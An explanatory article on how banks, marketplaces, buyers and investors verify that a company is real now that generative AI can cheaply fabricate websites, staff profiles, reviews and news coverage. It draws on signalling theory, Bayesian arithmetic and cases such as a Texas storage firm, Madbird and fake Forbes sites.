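# Verifying that a company is real when AI can fabricate its public presence

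## What it means for a company to be real, and who checks

Company verification means establishing that a business exists and is what it claims to be, usually before money or goods change hands. Banks do it before they open an account, marketplaces before they admit a seller, corporate buyers before they place an order, and lenders and investors before they commit funds. Few of them see the company first-hand, so they rely on signals such as an entry in a company register, a website, staff profiles, documents, references and financial accounts. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and working code from a short description, has made many of these signals easy to fabricate.

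*How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a 2026 case in Texas that nobody has fully explained. Elliott and his colleagues at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica were finishing an investigation of a refinery startup, America First Refining. They had spent weeks going through old lawsuits, property records and registry filings on its chief executive, John Calce. Calce had also incorporated a separate firm, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, as a limited liability company (LLC, a common and simple form of US company). Shortly before publication, the reporters looked up Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals.

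Its website described a multinational with more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage across six global hubs. The front page named Houston, Rotterdam, Jurong and Fujairah. Elliott first thought the team had missed a major business belonging to the man at the centre of their story. That would have been odd, because everything else they had found suggested he was struggling to raise money for a single project in the United States.

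So the reporters began checking. According to the website, the chief executive was Sarah Jenkins, who had spent more than 20 years at major energy firms, and the chief technology officer, David Chen, had built the company's inventory system. The reporters could find neither of them online. Both names are common, which makes a failed search weak evidence, so they tried a more distinctive name from the management page. In the end they found no evidence that any of the executives or the storage terminals existed. The phone numbers were dead, and ProPublica's investigation reported that other web pages listed the same numbers for a taxi firm near Dallas, an obstetrics practice and a caterer in Houston. The domain name was new, and the page's source code still contained a note from an AI website builder. With this kind of tool, according to the web host Hostinger, "describing what you want to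 build is enough" to generate the code and design.

Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above ordinary search results, made things worse by twice repeating the website's claims as facts about the company. A reporter looking for a second source was getting the website's own claims, reworded.

None of these clues would prove much alone. Many honest startups have a new domain and an AI-built website, and a small firm may well let a phone line lapse. Together the clues were suspicious because the page described a business with 850 staff on several continents, and a company that size does not normally have a brand-new domain and no traceable executive. The reporters also had weeks of background on Calce's finances, which a supplier or bank clerk looking at the same page would not have had.

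Who made the site and why is unknown. A lawyer's letter denied any link to it. Calce incorporated the LLC, but that does not show that he commissioned the website. A template full of filler text that went live by accident could look much the same to an outsider as a deliberate deception.

### Four questions inside one

Asked whether Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals was a real company, a careful person would have to answer "in one sense, yes". The word "real" is doing too many jobs. It helps to split it into four questions, each with a short name:

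1. Registration. Does a company of this name exist in law?
2. Control. Who owns it and directs it?
3. Operation. Does it do any business?
4. Claims. Are the specific things it tells others about itself (headcount, premises, customers, revenue) true?

The Brownsville LLC was registered, but who controlled it was only partly established. The reporters knew who had incorporated it, but an incorporator need not be the owner, and nobody could say who was behind the website presented as the company's. As for operation, the reporters found no sign of any terminal. Only the website and Google's summary of it supported the claims.

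Companies often meet one test of being real and fail the next, usually for innocent reasons. Many businesses on the British company register, for example, are winding down or have already stopped trading. Companies House's *Companies register activities FYE 2025* (2025) reports 5,427,787 companies on the register at the end of March 2025, but only 4,872,293 excluding those in dissolution or liquidation, which made up roughly a tenth of the total. Turnover is also fast. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK, January to March 2026* (2026) reports 204,612 new companies and 190,836 dissolutions in those three months, with another 438,990 companies in the course of dissolution at the end of March. The registrar can begin removing a company that it believes has stopped trading, for instance because it hasn't received accounts, but the company stays on the register until the process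 ends.

Other combinations are also possible. A sole trader may run a repair shop without forming a company, which is operation without registration. A haulage firm with a dozen lorries may advertise two hundred, making its claim false even though its registration, control and operation all check out. Or every answer may be yes for the company, but the person sending the invoice has nothing to do with it. This is impersonation, and it belongs under control because someone is acting in the company's name without authority.

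People who have had to write binding rules for this have divided the problem in a similar way. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of browser makers and the firms that issue security certificates for websites, sets the requirements for "extended validation" certificates, which tie a website to an identified organisation. Its *EV Guidelines 2.0.3* require separate checks of legal, physical and operational existence, along with checks for a verified way to contact the organisation and for the authority of the person who signs on its behalf. The checks do not cover headcount or revenue, and a company could pass them all with an invented customer list.

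### Shells, nominees and the people behind them

Many terms in this field describe companies for which the answer to one of the four questions is no or is hard to get. The most familiar is *shell company*, a registered company with no significant operations or assets of its own.

Official definitions of a shell company differ slightly. FATF–Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint study by the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and the international network of financial intelligence units, describes a company without independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business activities or employees. FinCEN's *Potential Money Laundering Risks Related to Shell Companies* (2006), guidance from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes companies that typically have no physical presence beyond a mailing address and little or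 no independent economic value. FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from the manual for US bank examiners, describes an entity "without a physical presence in any country".

A holding company that only owns valuable shares fits FinCEN's description comfortably but fits the FATF–Egmont wording much less well. Physical presence is also a poor way to tell shells from other companies if someone can rent it. FinCEN warned in 2006 that people who form shells could buy an office "service package" to suggest a more substantial local business. Such a package often included a state business licence, a street address, an office with staff during business hours, a telephone listing with a receptionist, and personalised voicemail. People could therefore fake a company's outward appearance before generative AI, though this method required paying for office services.

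FinCEN stressed that most shell companies are lawful. People form them to hold shares or intangible assets such as patents, to move currency and assets within a country or across borders, or to carry out a merger. FinCEN told banks that its advisory was not meant to make them turn shell companies away. Its "most" seems to be a regulator's judgement rather than a count, but it is plausible because many routine transactions need a legal entity with no operations of its own.

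The FATF–Egmont study examined 106 cases in which someone had hidden the ownership of assets, and found that shell companies were a key feature of the schemes. Because every case involved concealment, the sample bears on how often people who conceal assets use shell companies. It doesn't show how often shell companies conceal anything, which is what a bank dealing with one would want to know.

Unlike a shell, a *front company* is a functioning business, with real trade and staff, that disguises illicit money. Someone who visits the premises will find what the company described, because the problem is who controls it and what else passes through its accounts. Fronts were less common than shells in the 106 cases.

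A *shelf company* is one that somebody registers and leaves idle to sell later with an older registration date. The buyer may want to skip the paperwork, or may want a company that appears to have been operating for, say, eight years, since many checkers take age as a sign of stability. In the second case, the registration date is accurate but misleading, because the company was idle.

A *synthetic business* is a company built on invented or stolen details in order to obtain accounts, credit or payments. Because the definition includes purpose, the term does not fit Brownsville on present evidence. The details on the website appear to be invented, but nobody has shown what they were for. A synthetic business may or may not be a shell in the legal sense. Some have a genuine registration with false people behind it, and others use the registration of an honest firm.

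The *beneficial owner* is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of who is named on paper. A *nominee* is a person named as director or shareholder who acts for someone else. FinCEN described three kinds of commercial nominee. Nominee officers and directors fill every post that appears in public records. Nominee stockholders hold the shares while the real owner keeps control through an irrevocable proxy, a standing right to vote them. A nominee bank signatory, often a lawyer or accountant, opens the account and passes on the owner's instructions without having to disclose the owner's name. An owner can also use companies instead of people, with one LLC owning another, until an outsider has little chance of following the chain even after identifying someone in it.

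Nominees are lawful in most countries, but the FATF–Egmont Group found them in a large majority of its cases. It regarded informal nominees, such as a spouse, child, cousin or business associate who lends a name, as a particular weakness. They are hard for a checker to detect because the passport is valid, the face matches it, and the person really is the director, but the documents don't show that somebody else gives the orders.

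### Who checks, and what they look at

Most of the checking is either *business verification* or *due diligence*. Business verification, known in the trade as KYB ("know your business"), is the set of checks that a bank, payment firm or marketplace runs on a company before and while serving it. Due diligence is the deeper investigation that an investor, lender or buyer makes before committing money. Of the four questions, business verification mainly covers registration and control, while due diligence mainly covers operation and claims.

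Business verification grew out of "know your customer" checks on individuals and is harder to do. According to *From KYC to KYB* (Romeo, 2026), an article for risk managers that draws mostly on firms selling these services, it aims to confirm that a business exists, is properly registered, has real people owning and running it, and is not engaged in illicit activity. A person has a birth date and, in the United States, a Social Security number and a credit file, but a new company may have almost no history. The checker must also run the full individual check on each beneficial owner, in addition to examining the business. Will Charnley of the intelligence company Liminal told Romeo that there is no central source of truth for companies, so many institutions still rely on caseworkers reading uploaded documents. In a Liminal study, 21% of banks and financial technology firms had automated their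 checks on businesses, against more than 85% for individuals. Vendors benefit if that gap looks wide, but relying on uploaded documents becomes a significant weakness once they are easy to forge.

The main checkers differ in what they need to know, and so in what they read.

| Who checks | Questions that matter most | Signals they typically read |
|---|---|---|
| Bank opening an account | Registration and control; operation in outline | Register entry, owners' identity documents, sanctions lists, licences, address, website; later, whether payments fit the stated business |
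| Marketplace admitting a seller | Registration and control; operation once sales begin | Register entry, tax number, identity documents, bank account; later, deliveries, complaints and reviews |
| Corporate buyer choosing a supplier | Registration, operation, and claims about capacity and quality | Register entry, references, certificates, samples, site visits, bank details on invoices |
| Lender | All four, with most weight on financial claims | Bank statements, tax returns, accounts, credit file, collateral |
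| Equity investor | All four, with most weight on claims about customers and growth | Accounts, contracts, customer calls, founders' backgrounds, product demonstrations |
| Auditor | Claims in the accounts | Ledgers, invoices, confirmations from banks and customers, stock counts |
| Consumer | Operation: will the goods arrive? | Website, reviews, search results, answers from AI assistants |

No single checker investigates all four questions in full for every company, because doing so would cost more than most transactions are worth. A marketplace that admits thousands of sellers cannot visit their warehouses, and a consumer spending forty dollars is not going to order a register extract. Each of these choices is sensible on its own, but people treat one checker's approval as an answer to questions that the checker never asked. A shopper who finds a seller on a well-known marketplace tends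 to assume that someone has looked into the business, when the marketplace may have checked a registration and a passport but not whether the seller has any stock. A corporate buyer takes similar comfort from a supplier's bank account, although the bank mainly wanted to know who owned the company. In the Brownsville case, the existence of a genuine LLC could make the website seem somewhat more credible, even though it corroborated nothing on the site.

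Some checking should happen even earlier, when a lawyer, an accountant or a company-formation agent sets up the company. In the FATF–Egmont study, professional intermediaries took part in most of the 106 cases. The investigators judged about half of these intermediaries complicit, leaving many who were negligent or did not notice, and only four reported anything suspicious. Because the study sampled concealment schemes, it over-represents intermediaries who failed, and its findings don't show how intermediaries perform in general. In a related survey of countries' supervision, 17% of participating jurisdictions placed no anti-money-laundering duties or supervision on these professions.

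Public information used to give some help to those later in the chain. One warning sign that FinCEN found repeatedly in banks' reports on shell companies was that the parties to a payment could not be identified through the internet, commercial databases or enquiries to the other bank. Finding nothing was a reason to ask more questions, and creating a convincing public presence took work. A compliance officer who searched for an obscure Texas LLC in 2006 would probably have found nothing and been suspicious. In the spring of 2026, someone searching for Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals could find a management team, six hubs and a summary from Google.

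## Why a signal loses value when it becomes cheap to fake

In 2006, an empty search result was a useful warning because a public presence cost a fabricator more than it cost a real company. The economist Michael Spence had worked out the logic of such cost differences for the job market in 1973.

### Spence's argument

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and has to judge by what the applicant presents. Spence called attributes that applicants cannot change, such as age, "indices", and those they can acquire "signals". His main example of a signal was education. His critical assumption was that less able applicants must spend more money, time, or effort to acquire a signal. Without that difference, everyone who faces the same wage offer makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

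In his numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Education adds nothing to anyone's output in this example, so its only use is as a signal. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount y\* and 1 to everybody else. A less productive applicant who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − y\*, which is less than 1 if y\* is above 1. A more productive applicant who meets it ends up with 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 if y\* is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, it is therefore worth meeting only for the more productive applicants, and the employer can tell the two groups apart.

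Spence also gave the general version, in which a level y of education costs the two groups a₁y and a₂y. To separate them, the employer's requirement has to lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. If some invention makes education ten times cheaper for everyone, the workable range moves from 1–2 to 10–20, and the employer can still separate the groups by asking for ten times as much. If the invention instead brings the two costs together, the range shrinks, and once they are equal no requirement works. A signal can therefore still work after it becomes cheap if it stays cheaper for the honest and there is more of it to ask for.

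A real haulier acquires the material for its website, such as photographs of its lorries, customer names and a staff list, in the course of running its business. A fabricator used to have to commission this material, but generative AI has removed much of that difference in effort. Buyers also can't sensibly demand a website ten times as convincing, because there is a limit to how convincing a website can be.

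Spence also showed that, under some employer beliefs, everyone acquires the education because anyone without it gets a lower wage. The employer then learns nothing from seeing it, yet the requirement persists. A polished website may be turning into this sort of requirement for small firms, which lose customers without one even though it proves very little.

### How much a signal is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on a signal. It is how much more often real companies show the signal than fake ones do, and at 1 the signal carries no information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

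odds that the company is real, after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before the signal come from the base rate, the share of fakes among all the companies that a checker sees.

In this illustrative example, a marketplace receives 10,000 applications, of which 2% are fake, so the odds that an applicant is real are 9,800 to 200, or 49 to 1. If 95% of the real firms and 30% of the fakes have a convincing website, the likelihood ratio is 95/30, or about 3.2, which raises the odds for a company with such a website to about 155 to 1. A quick look at the website therefore reduces the share of fakes from 2% of all applicants to 0.64% of those that pass.

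| Illustrative case | Fakes applying | Fakes passing | Real firms passing (of 9,800) | Fakes among those passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website check, 30% of fakes pass | 200 | 60 | 9,310 | 0.64% |
| Website check, 95% of fakes pass | 200 | 190 | 9,310 | 2% |
| Five independent signals, each as good as the website was at first | 200 | about 0.5 | about 7,580 | about 0.006% |
| Five signals from one generator, which fakes show as often as real firms | 200 | about 155 | about 7,580 | 2% |
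| Website check, 95% of fakes pass, ten times as many fakes | 2,000 | 1,900 | 9,310 | about 17% |

When fakes pass as often as real firms, the ratio is 1 and the check gives the marketplace no information about which firms are real. The marketplace would have done slightly better without it, because the check still turns away 490 honest firms with poor websites but now stops only 10 fakes, down from 140.

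Combining several signals, as checkers tend to say they do, helps less when the signals can be faked together. If five signals each have a likelihood ratio of 3.2 and are independent, the ratios multiply to more than 300, although requiring all five also excludes more than a fifth of honest firms. Independence here means that a fake with one of the signals is no more likely than other fakes to have the rest. But someone who generates a website can also generate staff profiles, a brochure, customer reviews and a press release the same afternoon, all consistent with each other. Google's summary of the Brownsville website was an extreme case, since it only repeated the site.

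The mistake can be large even if only some fakes use the generator. Suppose 30% do, and those fakes get all five signals. A clerk who multiplies the ratios will conclude that about one in 15,600 companies with all five signals is fake, when the correct figure is about one in 130.

Cheap fabrication can also increase the number of fake companies that apply. In the last row of the table, the number of fakes that get through rises from 60 to 1,900. Attempts increase tenfold, and better websites multiply the number that get through by about three. A marketplace that tracked only the quality of individual fakes would miss the rise in attempts, which is the larger factor.

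### When a fake pays

How many people try depends on whether trying is profitable. For a fabricator, a fake company pays when

p × G > c + k

where p is the probability that it passes the check, G is the average gain from a fake that passes, c is the cost of making it, and k is whatever the check itself costs the applicant, including fees, delay and the expected penalty for getting caught.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a successful fake gains the fabricator $2,000, the pass rate is 30%, and k is zero. Each attempt then brings in $600 on average. If putting together a plausible company by hand costs $700, an attempt loses money on average, so fabricators have no financial reason to try. If a generator cuts the cost to $20, each attempt makes an average profit of $580 even though the fake is no better, and the fabricator has reason to make many more. To stop this by detection alone,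 the checker would have to cut the pass rate to 1%. The alternative is to make each attempt cost the fabricator another $580.

Raising k also burdens honest firms, because they have to go through the same check. If a longer questionnaire takes a real applicant an evening but takes a fabricator only one more instruction to a chatbot, it reverses Spence's condition, which requires a signal to be harder for the fabricator to produce than for the honest firm.

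### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Freelance hiring provides some of the clearest measurements of a written signal losing its value. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024 on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers bid for short contracts. They used a large language model (LLM, the technology behind ChatGPT) to score how closely each cover letter engaged with the job post, and lowered the score if the worker had pasted the letter almost unchanged from another application.

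Before ChatGPT, the average applicant spent about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing a cover letter. Workers who took longer wrote more specific letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker as much as lowering their bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $150. By the spring and summer of 2024, that improvement was worth only a $14.85 reduction. The increase in hiring chances from a comparable improvement in the letter fell from between 30% and 40% to about 10%, and a well-tailored letter no longer predicted that a worker would finish the job with a five-star rating.

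The cover letters' scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a specific letter from a vague one, but that difference no longer predicted who would do good work. When workers used the platform's own AI tool, those who spent less time on an application sent better-tailored letters. Meanwhile, applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert also estimated that if cover letters carried no information, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These estimates come from a simulation based on data from before ChatGPT, and nobody has observed the effect in actual hiring.

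A comparison of hiring before and after ChatGPT's release is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT could also have changed the jobs that employers post or how freelancers do them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines a narrower change, Freelancer.com's unannounced release of a letter-writing tool to workers on certain paid plans in April 2023. After the release, the link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%, and the link with job offers vanished. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and they discounted letters written without it by about 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, but it seems likely that employers also gave less weight to letters people wrote themselves.

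When deciding whom to call back, employers gave 22% more weight to work history on the platform, which applicants could not write for themselves. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion over the five months they could observe, so the market kept working with work history as a substitute for the lost signal.

Lending shows a similar adjustment, though only in simulation. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) took loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on the US lending site Prosper, used ChatGPT to rewrite the borrowers' descriptions, and trained a model of lenders' decisions to choose which loans to fund. When the simulated lenders kept judging as before, they approved bad loans at more than twice the previous rate, and their return fell from 23.9% to 14.5%. When they adapted, partly by relying more on hard information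 such as credit records, their return recovered to 20.6%, still about three points below the original.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this retreat to records. In its model, an employer sees each applicant's credentials and work history and can also ask for reports that applicants may inflate. As applicants come to differ more in how easily they can inflate their reports, the best rule for employer and applicants together moves towards ignoring the reports. This holds for every possible screening rule in the model, including elaborate ones that involve chance. An employer who disregards the burden on applicants may still demand reports, and the effort of producing them can cancel out nearly all the benefit of being hired.

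Newcomers have no records to rely on. A two-month-old startup applying for a bank account is in much the same position as a freelancer with no reviews. Qian and Yu propose admitting applicants with strong records directly and letting some of the others qualify through a demanding report. This captures most of the value that reports still have, but that value shrinks as inflating reports gets easier for some applicants.

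### Where the comparison with hiring fails

Checking whether a company is real is in one respect easier than judging a freelancer's skill. A fake company may have no premises, staff or customers, so one well-chosen fact can expose it. An employer assessing a freelancer is judging how good a real person is, and no single fact will expose a mediocre programmer.

In other respects, verifying a company is harder than the task Spence's employer faces. The proportions of the two groups in Spence's model are fixed, whereas a fabricator can keep adding fake companies as long as they expect to profit from each one. Spence's employer also learns from every hire and corrects mistaken beliefs about what education indicates. A bank may not discover a fake customer until the money has gone, and it seldom finds out whether an applicant it rejected was real. It will therefore struggle to measure the likelihood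 ratios of its checks, and its estimate of how many fakes pass will leave out those it never caught.

AI does not always degrade a signal. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which 343 people wrote job applications or startup pitches in a field they knew and one they did not, first alone and then with ChatGPT. About 800 evaluators with experience of hiring or investing tried to identify the experts. ChatGPT raised their errors by 4–9% and made them 6–9% more interested in more expensive checks, such as background investigations. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped the experts more than the non-experts, and evaluators got better at telling them apart. A small exporter with real customers and poor English may benefit in the same way if AI helps it set out details that a foreign buyer can verify.

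In the experiments, people on an online research panel used the ChatGPT of 2023 to bluff about their expertise. The results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in company fraud today.

### A yardstick for judging signals

A signal that a company is real keeps its value as long as fake companies rarely show it, and they will rarely show it if faking it costs more than it earns them. This implies four tests.

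1. Who controls the source? A company can write whatever it likes on its own website. It cannot easily rewrite what a bank, a tax office or a customer has recorded in the course of its own work, which makes such records closer to Spence's indices. They are also less likely to share an author with the company's other evidence, so the likelihood ratios can more safely be multiplied. This advantage disappears if the record-keeper only copies down what the company reports.

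2. Does the cost of faking recur for every extra company? A website template that took a month to perfect costs almost nothing to use for the thousandth time. Rent on a real warehouse comes due for each one.

3. Does faking need time or accomplices? Software cannot produce three years of trading in an afternoon, although a patient seller can age many shelf companies side by side. Accomplices want paying, and any of them may make a mistake or talk to the police.

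4. Does a named person risk punishment? Signing a true declaration costs an honest director next to nothing, while signing a false one can mean a fine or prison. Few costs fall so squarely on the dishonest. The deterrent is only as strong as the chance of getting caught, however, and it is close to zero if the name on the form belongs to the victim of an identity theft.

The Brownsville website fails all four. Its maker could write anything on it, could have made a hundred more for very little money, did not need time or partners, and has still not been identified.

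## How websites, staff, reviews and press coverage are fabricated

Madbird, a design agency that operated from London in 2020 and 2021, shows how people faked a company before generative AI. *Jobfished*, a year-long BBC investigation published in 2022, found that Madbird's director, Ali Ayad, registered the company the day he interviewed a sales manager for it. Madbird later hired more than 50 people, who worked from home on commission. One of them pitched to 10,000 possible clients in five months. Their supposed senior colleagues had email accounts and LinkedIn profiles, and somebody using one of their names joined a staff meeting on Zoom.

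At least six of those senior colleagues did not exist. The photograph of the supposed co-founder, Dave Stanfield, showed a beehive maker in Prague who had never heard of the company. Most of the design portfolio came from other people's websites. A pitch document repeated one that the London firm Hatched had written in 2016, in places word for word. Ayad disputed most of the BBC's points and never gave a full account of who had done what.

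A new designer, Gemma Brett, began to uncover the scheme when she looked up her commute. Google Street View showed a block of flats at the office address, and an estate agent confirmed that the building was residential. Brett and a colleague then ran reverse image searches, which look for other copies of a picture online, and found the sources of the portfolio and some of the faces. The BBC later contacted all 42 brands that Madbird had listed as clients, and none of those that replied had worked with it. In *An Elaborate Employment Con in the Internet Age* (2022), the security writer Bruce Schneier noted that the fakery was shallow and quickly exposed once anybody looked.

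Much of the evidence against Madbird came from finding the originals of material it had copied: the beehive maker, the stock-library model and the 2016 document. Generative AI removes this kind of evidence, because a newly generated face or pitch has no original to find. The evidence from the block of flats and the 42 brands would remain.

### Websites and product pages

Anyone imitating a small brand's online shop used to have to learn web development or pay a developer, then recover the cost before a victim reported the site. McCarty Carino (2026), a reporter for the US radio programme Marketplace, nearly bought hair products from an imitation of the Italian brand Davines, which appeared as a paid link at the top of a Google search. The page had no misspellings or clumsy graphics, but an extra letter in the web address gave it away.

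The security firm Netcraft told Marketplace that in 2025 it had identified 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands. There could be far fewer operators than sites, because one operator may run hundreds. The count covers only imitations of existing brands and excludes invented companies. Netcraft recognises AI-made sites partly by patterns in their code, so it could miss sites with tidier code.

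The Australian financial regulator, ASIC, has published a broader figure. *An AI investment scam journey*, on its consumer site Moneysmart, reports that ASIC removed more than 19,400 online scams in the 2025/26 financial year, up 182%, which implies about 6,900 the year before. The total includes fake websites, social media advertisements and phishing, and ASIC doesn't say how many were made with AI. Removals also rise when a regulator searches more. Neither figure measures what share of the companies a bank or marketplace checks are fake.

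A detailed website used to be a reasonable sign that a business existed, because writing dozens of consistent pages about a fake one was tedious. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation's *How AI is being used to create sophisticated scams* (2025) describes how a fraud analyst it calls Leon received a cold call about shares in a mining company. The websites of the mining company and the investment firm promoting it had weekly blog posts, board members with photographs and university degrees, the locations of several mines, and downloadable company policies. Leon believed the scammers had used AI to produce them. He said that if someone he trusted had sent him the site, he would not have examined it more closely.

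The investment firm, APPC Capital Singapore, had an active registration number, which was the most prominent credential on the site. But investment firms in Singapore need a licence, and the country's financial regulator did not list the firm as a licence holder. The registration had little bearing on whether the firm could lawfully sell shares.

Scammers can also mass-produce websites without AI. In *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions*, Markovic (2026) reports that the security company Malwarebytes traced more than 100 websites to the same $249 commercial starter kit, which includes billing, user accounts and file storage. The sites sold subscriptions to AI tools for up to $2,000 a year. Some copied the names of known products, and others used brands with no public history. Visitors signed in through Google's real login page, which made the sites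 look more trustworthy but confirmed only that Google had handled the login.

A checker who finds a product page can ask to use the product. Several of the sites that Malwarebytes examined made visitors upload documents or recordings before they could try anything, which is a good reason to stop. A working demonstration used to be strong evidence of a technical team, but coding agents can now build working software, so it is weaker evidence of how many people the company employs or whether it has any customers.

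### Faces, biographies and profiles

Madbird's stolen photographs were free, but anyone could find the originals with an image search. To avoid this with new portraits, Madbird would have had to pay models, who might have revealed the deception. An image generator can make a new face for almost nothing, and there is no model for anyone to find.

Looking closely is a poor substitute for searching. The British consumer organisation Which? showed two real and two AI-made videos to a representative sample of 514 UK adults. According to CX Network's *Virtual influencers being used for customer acquisition* (2026), 70% could not correctly tell which were which. If a correct answer meant getting all four right, someone guessing would fail about 94% of the time, so the viewers did better than chance. A 70% failure rate is still far too high for a bank to rely on a clerk's visual judgment, and video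 generators have improved since many of the familiar tips about odd hands and lighting circulated.

A biography is easier to test than a face because it names other organisations, which can check its claims however polished the writing is. Ayad's profile carried an endorsement from a supposed creative director at Nike. Nike told the BBC in writing that it had never employed anyone under Ayad's name or aliases, and neither of the universities he named could find him among its former students.

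Many invented staff have no past outside the company's own pages. The editor-in-chief of the South Florida Standard, a local news site, was supposedly Sofia Delgado, a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. Reporters at The Florida Trib found that Delgado and her colleagues were AI creations with generated headshots (*The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*, reprinted by WLRN, 2026). Apart from a few social media accounts opened in early 2026, with no posts or followers, most had no trace elsewhere.

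A missing online history is more suspicious in some jobs than in others. Journalists publish under their own names, so an experienced editor with no earlier articles is very odd. A warehouse manager at a forty-person haulage firm may have no online presence at all, so a checker who treats that as suspicious will mostly flag real people. Old accounts with years of exchanges with identifiable people are harder to fabricate than new ones, although a fabricator can buy or hijack them.

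### Family shops and satisfied customers

Online retailers have invented sympathetic sellers for ordinary goods. *Scores of online resellers are using AI to fool customers* (Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) identified dozens of shops that used AI images and videos to pose as struggling craftsmen or family businesses. George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps all claimed to be selling the stock of a retiring cap maker. A musician from Illinois, moved by an advertisement about a workshop supposedly running since 1973, bought caps and added a tip. The caps shipped from mainland China and disappointed him.

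A buyer looking at only one of these shops would have had little evidence to judge it by. By comparing many, the reporters found four almost identical videos in which different middle-aged men, apparently in the same garage, recited the same script. They also visited the address given for Aluné, supposedly a New York lamp boutique closing after two decades. The address was between Chanel and Versace shops on one of the city's most expensive streets, and they found no sign that the boutique had ever been there.

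The cap sellers were operating businesses that delivered caps but made false claims about who they were. Checking only whether customers received a parcel would not have exposed them. Popularity was not a reliable sign of honesty either. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes seven similar accounts whose videos of supposedly handmade goods had drawn hundreds of thousands of views.

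Reviews on a seller's own website are not independent, because the seller controls what appears there. Brandt (2026), in *Nu misbruges endnu en dansk virksomhed*, an article from the Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet, describes a firewood seller that presented itself as a Danish family firm while misusing a real company's identity. Its page displayed five-star reviews praising the quick delivery. Nothing in the case points to AI, and a few short reviews are easy to write without it. AI makes a difference when someone wants thousands of reviews, because it can word each one differently, and checkers used to catch bulk reviews by their repeated phrases. The Ohio Attorney General's *Beware of AI-generated customer reviews* (2025) warns that some companies now generate reviews with AI.

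Supposedly independent product-testing sites can also be marketing. *Virksomhed bag 'Bedst i test'-hjemmesider betaler bøde på 400.000 kroner* (Juul, 2026) reports that the company behind a group of Danish "best in test" websites was fined 400,000 kroner. *Du bliver ofte narret, når du går på testsider på nettet* (Zahle and Vibjerg, 2026) identifies the company as a marketing agency in Aarhus and reports that the Danish consumer ombudsman is receiving more and more complaints about sites that only pretend to test products.

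A review is stronger evidence when a marketplace has tied it to a payment and a delivery, because a fabricator then has to place an order for each one. Even so, a seller with only good reviews may just be a few weeks old. Experts told ABC News that by the time disappointed buyers post complaints, the shop has often closed or moved on to another product.

### News coverage

A newspaper article about a company used to imply that a reporter had found it worth covering and an editor had agreed. Faking a whole newspaper was possible, but it required a steady supply of writing, which AI can now provide. The South Florida Standard published three stories every day by running other outlets' articles through AI. Its operator, Drew Chapin, who runs an online reputation firm, said he had set up 17 such sites. He showed a reporter how to make a local news site, with a masthead, staff biographies and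 articles, in 15 minutes using a $10 domain name and a short prompt.

Chapin called the project an experiment in how search engines treat his clients' unwanted results. His firm helps people push old news about themselves lower in search results. At least nine of the invented reporters across three sites shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The site's administrators had at first told The Florida Trib that the matches were coincidental. A lender who searches for a borrower's name and finds a page of motoring columns may never reach the court report below them.

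Chapin said the experiment did not work very well, because search engines could tell his sites from established newspapers. The 17 sites had more than 3,500 pages and drew about 44,000 visitors, or roughly a dozen per page. That is too few for anyone seeking a mass audience, but a company trying to impress one investor doesn't need search traffic, because it can send the link directly.

Fake news sites can gain credibility by using the name of a well-known publication. *Fake Forbes websites and the PR agency offering guaranteed coverage* (Waugh, 2026) examined Forbes LA and Forbes Liechtenstein, which Forbes confirmed were both fake. The sites posted dozens of stories a day, many of them promoting particular companies. A representative of the public relations agency Baden Bower appeared to offer the trade publication Press Gazette guaranteed placement on Forbes LA for a fee. Detection software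 rated much of the writing as AI-generated, but this is weaker evidence than Forbes's confirmation because such software makes mistakes and real publishers also use AI.

To check a claim of press coverage, the checker should look for the article on the publication's own site, and then ask what the reporter verified. The BBC went to the original publication to check a picture on Ayad's Instagram account that showed him modelling in an open copy of British *GQ*. It obtained the issue and found a watch advertisement on page 63 instead.

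### Code repositories and malicious start-ups

Some fabricators want access to a victim's computer, so their fake company only has to seem real until the victim installs something. *Crypto Wallets Continue to be Drained in Elaborate Social Media Scam* (2025), by the security firm Darktrace, describes fake start-ups in AI, gaming and cryptocurrency. Their operators contacted people on social media and offered to pay them to test software, which stole from their cryptocurrency wallets. To look established, the start-ups had product documentation, blogs, verified social media accounts that the operators had taken over, and repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One supposed games company, Eternal Decay, displayed photographs altered to show it at conferences. Its code came from an open-source project and had been renamed to look original.

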